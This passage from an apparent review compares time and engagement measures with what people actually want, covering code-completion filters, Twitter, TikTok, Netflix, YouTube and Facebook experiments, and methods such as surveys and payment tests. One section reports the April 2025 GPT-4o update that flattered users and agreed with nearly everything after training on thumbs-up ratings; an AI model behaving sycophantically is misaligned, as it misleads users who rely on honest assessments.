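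The trigger model blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think users changed how they worked with the editor, which created more occasions for suggestions. If so, a calculation from old records, like the one for Copilot, can't fully predict a filter's effect.

A similar filter at a research centre appears to have done better. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) report that acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after they introduced it. Most of this rise came from showing 35% fewer suggestions. But the number accepted also rose, from 427 to 486, although the editor had slightly fewer opportunities to make suggestions. Removing suggestions can't by itself increase that number, so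 developers may have paid more attention to the remaining suggestions, or they may have been getting used to the tool, since the researchers compared one period with a later one. Only nine developers used the tool regularly.

The JetBrains team doubts that its measures capture real productivity. It expects the filter to make users think better of the suggestions, because research has linked accepting suggestions to feeling more productive. But it cites METR's first trial and says customers are unlikely to keep paying for a tool that makes them feel 20% faster while slowing them down.

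### From behaviour to wants

A live test with comparison groups, like the one at JetBrains, can show that a filter changes behaviour, but not that the change is an improvement when the measures move in different directions, as they did there. A programmer who hates interruptions might gladly give up a tenth of the code the editor completes for her to have a third fewer suggestions to dismiss, while one with sore wrists might not want the extra typing. To say which version of the editor is better, the company needs to know how its users would make that trade, which the acceptance and cancel rates don't measure.

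Records are better evidence of what people want when people have made a deliberate effort to do something. Lehmann and colleagues' volunteers left out apostrophes and then added them using the suggestion bar, which is good reason to think they wanted that particular help. Doing nothing is much weaker evidence, since someone who leaves suggestions switched on may never have thought about the setting.

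Designers can learn more about what people want by giving them more choices. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion. If programmers pressed it often, the company would learn that its filter was too strict. Without the shortcut, it can't tell whether anyone would have wanted the hidden suggestions. For phones, Lehmann and colleagues suggest replacing the single on/off switch with separate settings for uses such as capital letters and contractions. A typist who kept the contractions and turned off the rest would show a fairly precise preference, although it might rest on a mistaken belief about which uses save her time.

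## Recommender systems: experiments and changes of objective

Logs from keyboards and code editors record what people accept but rarely what they think of it. Researchers who study recommender systems have more often collected both behavior and opinions, by asking people about the posts a feed chose for them or by paying them to stop using a service. On Twitter, ranking by engagement gave people political posts they were less keen to see. Many students use TikTok daily but would pay to have it disappear from their campus. On Netflix, however, better recommendations led people to watch slightly more and find more titles they liked.

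### How weights decide the order

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms ranks candidate videos for its feed. The system predicts how long the user would watch each video and how likely she is to take actions such as sharing it, then combines these predictions into a single score. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. The company sets the weight of each prediction to suit its business goals.

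Twitter's ranking worked similarly. In April 2023 it used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

An invented feed with three predictions shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that

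score = chance of a click + expected minutes of viewing + w × chance of a reply

where w is the weight on replies.

| | Chance of a click | Expected viewing | Chance of a reply | Score if w = 5 | Score if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 30% | 2 minutes | 1% | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Political argument | 20% | 1 minute | 10% | 1.70 | 3.20 |

The cooking video comes first when w is below about 12, and the argument comes first when w is above that. A company that sets w at 20 is treating one reply as worth 20 minutes of viewing. More data would improve the predictions but wouldn't show what a reply is worth to the person who writes it, who may be thanking a friend or quarrelling with a stranger.

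### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's weights gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

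The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
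| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the engagement ranking serves revealed preferences but not stated ones. The evidence supports this for political posts. The conclusion is a little too strong for all posts together, because the ranking that increased time on Twitter also showed people posts they rated slightly higher.

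The researchers then built a third feed for each person by taking the same set of about 20 posts and keeping the ten that the person had most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and people felt happier reading them. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore make them happier partly by showing them less disagreement.

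This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained far fewer attacks than the two original feeds and no more posts from the reader's own side. Half of the posts in this pool were there because they attracted engagement, and a platform with a larger pool might also find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

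The researchers assembled the third feed afterwards from people's answers, so it was bound to do well on those answers. Nobody used it, so they couldn't tell whether people would have read it for as long or come back to it. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

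*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a wider gap for news. Young adults said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, which means they tended to move down the items that the engagement-maximising feed put at the top. This fits the result for political posts on Twitter. The same may not happen with music or cooking videos, where people may have less reason to disapprove of what they click on.

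### Recommendations that nobody picks

If engagement is a poor guide, a platform could instead rank items by how much people say they value them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why this can fail too. For example, one of them once ordered "Lawrence of Arabia" on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

In their model, every item has some enrichment for a user, which is what she really gets from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options include whatever else she could be doing. The model resembles the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, but it describes which item people choose, not how long they stay.

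The next table puts invented numbers on examples from the paper, for someone whose choices depend 25% on enrichment and 75% on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 10 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Outside the platform: online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Outside the platform: revising for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

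Suppose she would otherwise gamble. If the platform recommends only the lecture, she gambles and gains nothing. If it recommends the science show, she watches it and gains 6. If it recommends the show and the cat videos together, she picks the cat videos and gains 2, so adding a recommendation makes her worse off.

Now suppose she would otherwise revise for an exam. The science show would draw her away from something better, so the platform should recommend either nothing or the lecture, which she will ignore. Time on the platform is a bad sign here, though it was a good one in the first case. The best recommendation depends on what she would do instead, which a platform usually can't see.

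Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full information about users should always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user picks something else. This rule did best in every scenario they tested on 1,000 simulated users. When the platform's items were on average more enriching than the alternatives, a system that maximised clicks beat one that simply recommended the most enriching items, because it kept people away from less enriching alternatives.

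The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the results can't show whether real people do. A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which films people were offered and chose, and they assumed that the ratings measured enrichment alone. To apply the rule, a platform would also need to know how much its users value their alternatives, which Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring with brief surveys. The model's practical warning holds even without precise measurements. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated wishes could have been better by the reader's own standards and still have lost her to another app.

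### A reminder to go to sleep

For one week in 2022, the Chinese video platform tried to reduce time spent by promoting short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. In this experiment, the system added a bonus to the videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users, and removed it for each user after sending her one reminder.

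Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would watch, which left it with little data to correct the error. By their account, when those users watched the reminders, the system learned from their response and recommended more similar videos. In support of this, the researchers found that celebrity videos took up a larger share of the feed after the campaign.

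Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between the videos and what users wanted. They infer this from use, which is doubtful evidence of what people want late at night. Someone who meant to stop at one o'clock and was still watching celebrities at two may have discovered a new interest, or may have been unable to put the phone down. The platform itself had presented the campaign as a remedy for unhealthy habits. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that a company can't judge such a campaign by how many people see the reminder, because the system may treat every response to it as a reason to show them more.

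### Leaving alone and leaving together

Researchers can also study what a service is worth by having people give it up. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports two randomised experiments that Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated their account for six weeks and others for only the first week. More than 35,000 people took part, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works.

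People who stayed off Facebook for the full six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the others on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041 standard deviations. These effects are small. In a random pair with one person from each Facebook group, the person who had stayed away longer would be in the better emotional state about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. According to Northeastern's account, the benefit was between 15% and 22% of that of an average psychological treatment.

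So the time people spent on these services didn't make them happier on average, and may have made them slightly less happy. They may still have had good reason to spend it there, since people also use Facebook to follow the news or organise events, and someone might accept a slightly lower mood in return. The weeks before an election may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on social media.

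In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked over 1,000 American college students more directly what they would prefer, and attached money to the answers. The figures below, from a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), are the average values that current users put on a four-week break.

| Who deactivates the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
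|---|---|---|
| Only the person asked | Would have to receive $55 | Would have to receive $47 |
| The person asked, while other participants get offers to leave too | Would have to receive $39 | Would have to receive $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average student who uses TikTok would give it up on her own only if paid $55. The usual method would treat that $55 as the app's value to her, but she would also pay $24 for everyone on campus, including herself, to lose it. Together, the two answers mean that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse for her than being on a campus where nobody has it. She stays because she would be worse off leaving alone. Students who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more to have them gone.

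The share of users in this position is uncertain, but two measures put it at roughly a third or more for each app. Judged by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off with a campus-wide break. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without the platform, the order reversed, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying yes. The first measure concerned a month without the app on one campus rather than a world without it, which might explain some of the difference. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without Maps, which the researchers included as an app without a social side.

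Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. This problem differs from impulsive use. A student whose friends all make plans on Instagram is acting sensibly when she opens it, and she might still think so after long reflection. Her time on the app is good evidence that she prefers using it to being left out, but no evidence that she is glad it exists.

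A platform could not solve the problem just by improving what its ranking shows users. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting design features that make people feel left out when they aren't using the app. They note that college students differ from other users in many ways, and that the amounts would probably be different for older people and children.

### When people watch more and like more

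*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix experiment on the effects of improving recommendations, which involved 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the experiment.

| | Change with the improved recommender |
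|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles completed | +1.3% |
| Positive thumbs ratings | +0.57% |

The researchers counted a title as completed if someone watched it on the first day for at least a set time, or to the end if it was shorter. They tried minimums of 15, 30 and 45 minutes and got the same result. For someone who watches two hours a day, the increase in viewing is about 27 seconds. That is small, but it came from only two months of work on a system that engineers had been refining for about 20 years.

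People therefore watched more and found more titles that they finished or liked. But the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that lasted at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues point out that people tend to like titles less the more of them they play, so the extra plays may have lowered both shares even if nobody got a worse recommendation. They tried to correct for this but couldn't establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse than the old ones.

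The improved system also moved recommendations away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, a platform that maximised engagement showed only popular items and neglected people with unusual tastes. Netflix also trains its recommender on engagement, but the improved system evidently raised engagement by serving more specific tastes. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, so the model may still apply to people whose favourites are very obscure.

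Aridor and colleagues inferred the benefit to subscribers from plays, completion and ratings. The ratings are the best of this evidence because people gave them deliberately. But a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a title, not that she was glad to have spent the evening watching it. She can like all six episodes she watches and still wish she had gone to bed after the third.

In an earlier Netflix paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of two million users to estimate how much less people would watch with simpler recommenders. Engagement would fall by 4% with the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. They expect that people who keep subscribing are better off, but decline to make precise claims about what the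 recommendations are worth to users.

Their model offers some reassurance that Netflix is mostly finding suitable viewers for a title, not just steering people by placing it at the top of the screen. They compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't. Of the difference in how likely the two groups were to watch it, 51% arose because the first group was more inclined to watch the title anyway, and 42% because the recommendation had a larger effect on them than it would on others. Only 7% came from the effect a recommendation has on anyone. But a system could also become very good at finding people who can't resist a title, and the model can't be used to distinguish them from people who are grateful for it.

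Shopping offers firmer evidence of value, since buyers spend money. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses an experiment in which a large online retailer randomly gave some customers personalised rankings and others a list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. The paper uses a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. By this estimate, personalisation raised consumer surplus substantially, although the retailer's algorithm also favoured profitable products.

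The researchers estimated the surplus rather than observing it, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about why people stop searching. Even so, people spent more effort on the site and apparently got more out of it. A designer who assumed that extra browsing was wasted time would have rejected the better ranking.

The retailer and Netflix can both lose money when customers are dissatisfied, which may explain these results. A shopper can return a bad product or go elsewhere, and a subscriber who regrets the time she spent watching can cancel. Companies that earn money from each minute of attention have less reason to care whether users valued that time, at least until those users leave.

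### YouTube and Facebook change their objective

Some platforms have concluded that their own measure was misleading and replaced it. Their accounts are useful case reports because they describe decisions that outsiders could not otherwise see, but they are weaker evidence that the change helped, since a company picks which results to publish.

When YouTube moved from clicks to watch time around 2011–2012, it said that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Viewers leave quickly when a video isn't what they were promised, so watch time should reward such videos less. Gamba and colleagues offer a second explanation. Longer sessions create more opportunities to show advertisements, and YouTube was trying to make advertising profitable at the time. Both explanations can be true, and both predict the move to watch time. They differ only for videos that hold people's attention without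 being worth it, and Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time favours those videos.

YouTube later added surveys. In a 2021 post about its recommendations, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, explained that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts watch time as valued only when the rating is four or five. It trains a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would rate videos. The ratings measure whether people valued what they watched, which watch time alone doesn't, but the post doesn't establish how much weight the predicted ratings carry against other signals, or whether viewers became more satisfied. Like Netflix's thumbs, the ratings also apply to individual videos, so they can miss that someone spent longer watching in an evening than they wanted to.

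In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mostly with friends and family. The ranking would give priority to posts likely to start conversations. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook's willingness to accept less time spent suggests that it took the problem seriously, although it also argued that the change would be good for business in the long run. But "meaningful" is a judgement, and a ranking has to be based on something countable, such as comments. In the invented feed above, for example, a higher weight on replies put the political argument first. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism to do well under the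 new ranking. Less time spent and more comments would both have counted as success by the standards of the announcement, whether or not people enjoyed the conversations.

### Judging a chatbot by ratings and return visits

People usually come to AI assistants with a task, as they do with autocomplete, but a conversation can last as long as a session with a feed. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

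Return visits are a better proxy than time in that they don't reward dragging out a conversation. Someone who gets an answer in 20 seconds each morning counts as much as someone who chats for three hours. Kleinberg and colleagues also thought that returning might reflect a more considered choice than staying. But people also return out of habit, and the students in the TikTok experiment kept going back to an app that many would have paid to remove. Fear of missing out is presumably weaker with a chatbot, but people may rely on it more for work they used to do themselves.

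Return visits are also a form of engagement, and they matter commercially. OpenAI has reported record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth. The 2025 statement describes an intention but doesn't explain how the company finds out whether users did what they came to do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company would prioritize return visits or users' success if the two conflicted, for example if clearer answers meant that people needed to come back less often.

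A few months before that statement, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, a fault known as sycophancy, and the company withdrew it. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on another measure, short-term feedback.

OpenAI explained in a longer account in May that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The usual evaluations before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User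 Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results.

User ratings misled the company in this case, and time played no part. People had pressed a button to say whether an answer was good, which is closer to a stated preference than to engagement. A person who asks about her business plan may sincerely like being told that it is brilliant. She would probably rate the answer differently after the business had failed, but by then her original rating would already be in the training data. The writers who preferred AI paragraphs that exaggerated their opinions were in a similar position, since they approved of each text without seeing how it affected their readers.

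OpenAI hasn't shown that the ratings were the main cause. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the two.

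A developer would also have to choose when to ask people which version they preferred. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. An opinion that takes weeks to form is harder to collect than a thumbs-up, and harder to trace to one answer because the user has received hundreds by then.

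## Methods for detecting a gap between time and preference

Designers have at least six ways to check whether the system with the best times is also the one people want. Asking people what they like isn't always enough, because users gave good ratings to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. Each method can mislead, but mostly for different reasons, so a designer who has the resources to use two should choose two with different weaknesses.

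### Compare randomised versions

The simplest method is to assign people to versions at random, measure both time and preference, and check whether people prefer the version they work fastest with. Quinn and Zhai did this and found that people typed more slowly with the assertive keyboards but liked them better. Random assignment no longer prevents bias if people can withhold tasks from the study, as developers did in METR's second trial.

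Time and preference usually favour the same version. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, cite Nielsen and Levy's review of 57 studies, in which performance predicted preference in about three quarters of cases. But in raw data from 73 studies, Hornbæk and Law found a correlation of only 0.196 between satisfaction and measures of efficiency such as time, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The two results are compatible because Nielsen and Levy looked at which version did better in each study, while Hornbæk and Law correlated the scores of individual people, which vary for many other reasons.

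Comparing averages can miss a gap between time and preference, because the version that is fastest on average can also be the most popular while many individuals prefer one that is slower for them. In *SliceType*, Benligiray, Topal and Akinlar (2017) asked 37 students to type with their eyes on three on-screen keyboards for five minutes each. The researchers' own keyboard, SliceType, was both the fastest on average and the most popular. But 41% of the students preferred a keyboard other than their own fastest, and while 68% were fastest with SliceType, 54% preferred it. Some of these mismatches are probably noise, since a student's fastest keyboard could change from one short session to the next. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because the students didn't know which keyboard the researchers had designed.

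### Let people try both and choose

A rating has no consequences for the person who gives it, so a designer can get better evidence by letting people use both versions, showing them their times with each, and asking which they want to keep. This detects a preference for the slower version even among people who know it is slower.

Letting people try an alternative matters as much as letting them choose it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers. When the researchers required Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. When those people then had to choose without payment, 33% kept Bing. That is about 19% of everyone offered the money, or 16 times the share who chose Bing without a trial.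 Of those who kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected.

People also have to actively choose. The researchers paid a third group to make Bing their default for two days and did not ask them to choose a default afterward. Of those who kept using it, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to.

A designer can also vary how much slower one version is to find out how much time people would give up for it. Grudin and MacLean (1984) borrowed a technique from research on perception to measure such trade-offs quickly in *Adapting A Psychophysical Method To Measure Performance And Preference Tradeoffs*. MacLean, Barnard and Wilson (1985) found in *Evaluating the human interface of a data entry system* that people's choices implied different trade-offs from their performance.

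### A worked test

Suppose that 1,000 people try two versions of a keyboard and choose which to keep. Version B saves 1.2 seconds per message on average, but only 41% keep it. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 1,000) = 0.03

so the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 44%. A designer who looked only at time would release B, although most people chose the slower version A.

The designer had measured everyone's typing speed before the test and can now split them into equal halves.

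| | People | Kept B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typists | 500 | 125 (25%) | 21% to 29% |
| Slow typists | 500 | 285 (57%) | 53% to 61% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 38% to 44% |

Most slow typists want B. If the designer gives everyone B, 590 people get a version they didn't choose, and if she gives everyone A, 410 do. Giving A to fast typists and B to slow ones reduces the number to 340 (125 + 215). An easy-to-find setting could reduce it further.

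The average time can hide just as much. Here are two ways in which B could save 1.2 seconds overall:

| | Saving for fast typists | Saving for slow typists |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Case 2 | −0.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

In the first case, three quarters of fast typists turn down a version that saves them time, so they must either care about something else or misjudge the time. In the second case, most people in each half choose the version that is faster for them. Overall time and overall choice still favor different versions, but the designer would be wrong to conclude that people are giving up speed for something they value more. She should compare time and choice within each group, or within each person if she has enough data. She should also decide on the groups before the test, because if she tries 20 splits, one will probably show a difference by chance.

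Habit may have affected the result too. The designer can measure its effect by randomising which version is switched on when the question appears. Suppose that 51% choose B when B is on and 31% choose it when A is on. The difference suggests that 20% of people keep whatever they have. Of the other 80%, about 39% (31 ÷ 80) want B, so the faster version lacks a majority even when habit is excluded.

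### Ask what payment people would need

This test gives everyone's vote equal weight. If the 410 people who kept B would hate to lose it and the other 590 hardly care, B may still be the better choice for a keyboard that can have only one version.

A researcher can measure how much people care about B by asking each person for the smallest payment she would accept to give it up for two weeks. A computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gives up B and is paid the amount offered. Otherwise she keeps B and is paid nothing. She has no reason to exaggerate, because her figure determines whether she accepts the offer but not how large it is.

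The researcher can compare the payment a user asks for to give up B with the value of the time B saves her. At 50 messages a day, B saves 14 minutes in two weeks, which is worth $3.50 to someone who values her time at $15 an hour. If she asks for $10, she values B for more than the time it saves. If she asks for $1, something about B bothers her enough to cancel most of the benefit.

Allcott's team found that the payment people need to switch search engines varies widely. Bing's share among Google users rose to 31% when they were offered $1 to use it for two weeks, to 64% at $10, and to 74% at $25. Many people therefore barely cared which search engine they used, while about a quarter cared a great deal.

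Payments are a poor way to compare people with different incomes, because $10 means less to a richer person. People also tend to ask for more to give up something than they would pay to get it, so a careful researcher would ask half the participants what they would pay to gain B. Even an accurate figure can mislead when the value of a service depends on who else uses it, as with the students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid to have everyone leave.

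### Test the policy that the objective recommends

Another method tests the objective itself. Researchers estimate its parameters, such as the delay each suggestion causes, from real users and compute the policy that scores best on it. They then let people choose between that policy and others. Chitnis and colleagues re-estimated the typing parameters and computed the best-scoring policy, but did not give people that choice.

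If people reject the recommended policy, the researchers should first check whether it is the fastest. If it isn't, their estimates or their simulated user must be wrong, and the rejection isn't evidence of a gap. If it is the fastest and people turn it down after seeing their times, the objective probably leaves out something they care about. The researchers can then add a penalty for each suggestion and raise it until the recommended policy matches people's choices. They should test the penalty on a different keyboard before relying on it, as with Li and Feit's bonus for picking suggestions.

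The same approach works for the choice itself. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which people can be inattentive, face switching costs or have mistaken beliefs about quality. They estimate that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of people were persistently inattentive. Without these obstacles, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Treating market share as a direct measure of preference would therefore miss more than half of the people who would choose Bing.

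### Survey a random sample

A company with millions of users can ask a random sample of them a short question. It should also ask at random moments, because people who finish a video probably like it more than those who skip it. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys at Meta that appear after randomly chosen videos, whether or not the person watched the video.

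Many people won't answer surveys, so researchers usually weight the answers they get. If fast typists are half of all users but 80% of respondents, each slow typist's answer should count four times as much as a fast typist's. This works if the slow typists who answer resemble those who don't, but it fails when satisfaction itself affects who answers.

*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (Auerbach, 2025) examines a 2022 survey of US government staff. About a third of them responded, and 31% of respondents were not satisfied with their organisation. Standard weighting raised the estimate to 34%. But the share of dissatisfied answers fell from almost 35% when the survey opened to under 27% six weeks later. Auerbach argues that dissatisfied employees were about twice as likely to respond on any given day, so fewer of them were left to respond as the weeks passed. Auerbach estimates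 that only about 20% of all employees were dissatisfied, which would mean that weighting moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The method assumes that the two groups' relative eagerness to respond doesn't change abruptly, which nobody can check for people who never respond.

Survey respondents can also be more satisfied than non-respondents. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) uses a model to estimate customers' satisfaction from transcripts of their conversations with a company. The average predicted score was 3.62 for customers who returned a survey and 2.91 for the much larger number who didn't. A designer therefore can't assume that users who don't respond are happier or unhappier than those who do. One remedy is to pick a few non-respondents at random and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer. Another is to model who submits a survey, as *USM* (2024) does for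 a recommender system.

### Keep comparison groups for months

People may like a new version because it is new, or dislike it because they haven't yet learned to use it. To check for these effects, a company can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for months and measure both groups repeatedly. A preference that comes from novelty should fade, and one that depends on learning should grow.

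In the search experiment, everyone who accepted $10 to change their default started with Bing. After one week 66% of them were using it, after two weeks 60%, and after two months 46%. Shares in the comparison group stayed the same, so the decline wasn't part of a general trend. A one-week test would have overestimated how many people would stay.

It is unclear how long such a test should run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news service for research, found little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to have its full effect. Very few of the service's readers engaged with its weekly surveys, which is also a problem for any study that relies on asking the same people repeatedly.

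Long tests can also make a bad version look good. If users who dislike B leave, the remaining users will look satisfied, so the company should count everyone it originally assigned to B. To separate the effects of practice from seasonal effects or other changes to the product, it can give B to a second group two months later and compare users new to B with experienced ones in the same week.

### Estimating value from behaviour

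Survey answers are scarce, but platforms record behaviour constantly. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a way to estimate from that behaviour whether a user valued an item. In its model, value is unobserved, and clicks, replies and other behaviours are noisy signs of it. The designer links these behaviours to value through an "anchor", a signal whose meaning they trust. For Twitter notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

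An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose that people value half of all notifications and press the button on 2%. Since they press it only on unwanted ones, they must press it on 4% of those. For any behaviour,

share unwanted = press rate after that behaviour ÷ press rate for unwanted notifications

If people press the button on 3% of the notifications they click, the formula implies that 3 ÷ 4 = 75% of the clicked notifications were unwanted, so a click would be a sign of dislike.

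The researchers ran into this problem with a simpler version of their model. Most behaviours seemed to lower the chance that a person valued the notification, because people often click a notification to see what it is before they press the button. Suppose they press it on 8% of the unwanted notifications they click, instead of 4%. Then only 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% of clicked notifications are unwanted. People have to click before they can reply, so the 8% applies to replies as well. If they press the button on 0.6% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.6 ÷ 8 = 7.5% of those are unwanted and 92.5% are valued.

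The researchers estimated how clicking relates to value by comparing notifications chosen by an algorithm with others sent at random, which they assumed had no value. They call this a rough method that needs care, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may increase clicks without increasing value.

The full model starts from a 50% chance that a person values a notification and revises it according to what she does.

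| Behaviour | Estimated chance that she values the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicks on it | 65% |
| Watches the video | 77% |
| Replies | 93% |
| Stays on the post for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

In this model, time spent on a post is strong evidence of value, but time in the app is stronger evidence in some contexts than in others. If someone enters Twitter by opening a notification on her phone and then stays active for a long time, the estimated probability of value is 91%. If she was already in the app when she clicked the notification, it is only 64%, because she might have stayed anyway.

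The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the person did, must not influence the other behaviours, and must mean the same thing whatever led up to it. Twitter's "favourite" button would be a poor anchor because people also use it to bookmark a post or end a conversation. On a keyboard, deleting a suggested word right after accepting it might work as an anchor, although some people will delete a good suggestion because they have changed their minds about the sentence.

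The meaning of "value" also depends on the choice of anchor. A person who can't stop watching may never press "See less often" on the videos that keep her awake, so the model would count them as valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether the estimates looked reasonable relative to one another. They recommend also comparing the estimates with survey answers, studying why people press each button, and monitoring whether users complain or leave once a platform optimises for the estimate.

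### When the methods disagree

A designer who uses several methods will sometimes get conflicting answers. She can often find the reason by changing one condition and asking again.

| Conflict | Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People keep B but say they dislike it | Habit | Switch B off and make everyone choose again |
| People praise B but stop using it | Politeness | Don't reveal which version is the designer's, and collect answers anonymously |
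| People rate B differently a week later | Poor memory, or a change of mind | Ask during use as well as afterwards |
| People want A before using B, and B afterwards | Learning, or a preference for whatever is familiar | Return them to A for a few weeks and ask again |

Some conflicts between time and preference disappear if the designer asks people only what they can know. Hornbæk and Law found that people's perceptions generally don't correlate with objective measures of the same thing. It is therefore better to time a message with a clock and ask the user whether she minded how long it took.

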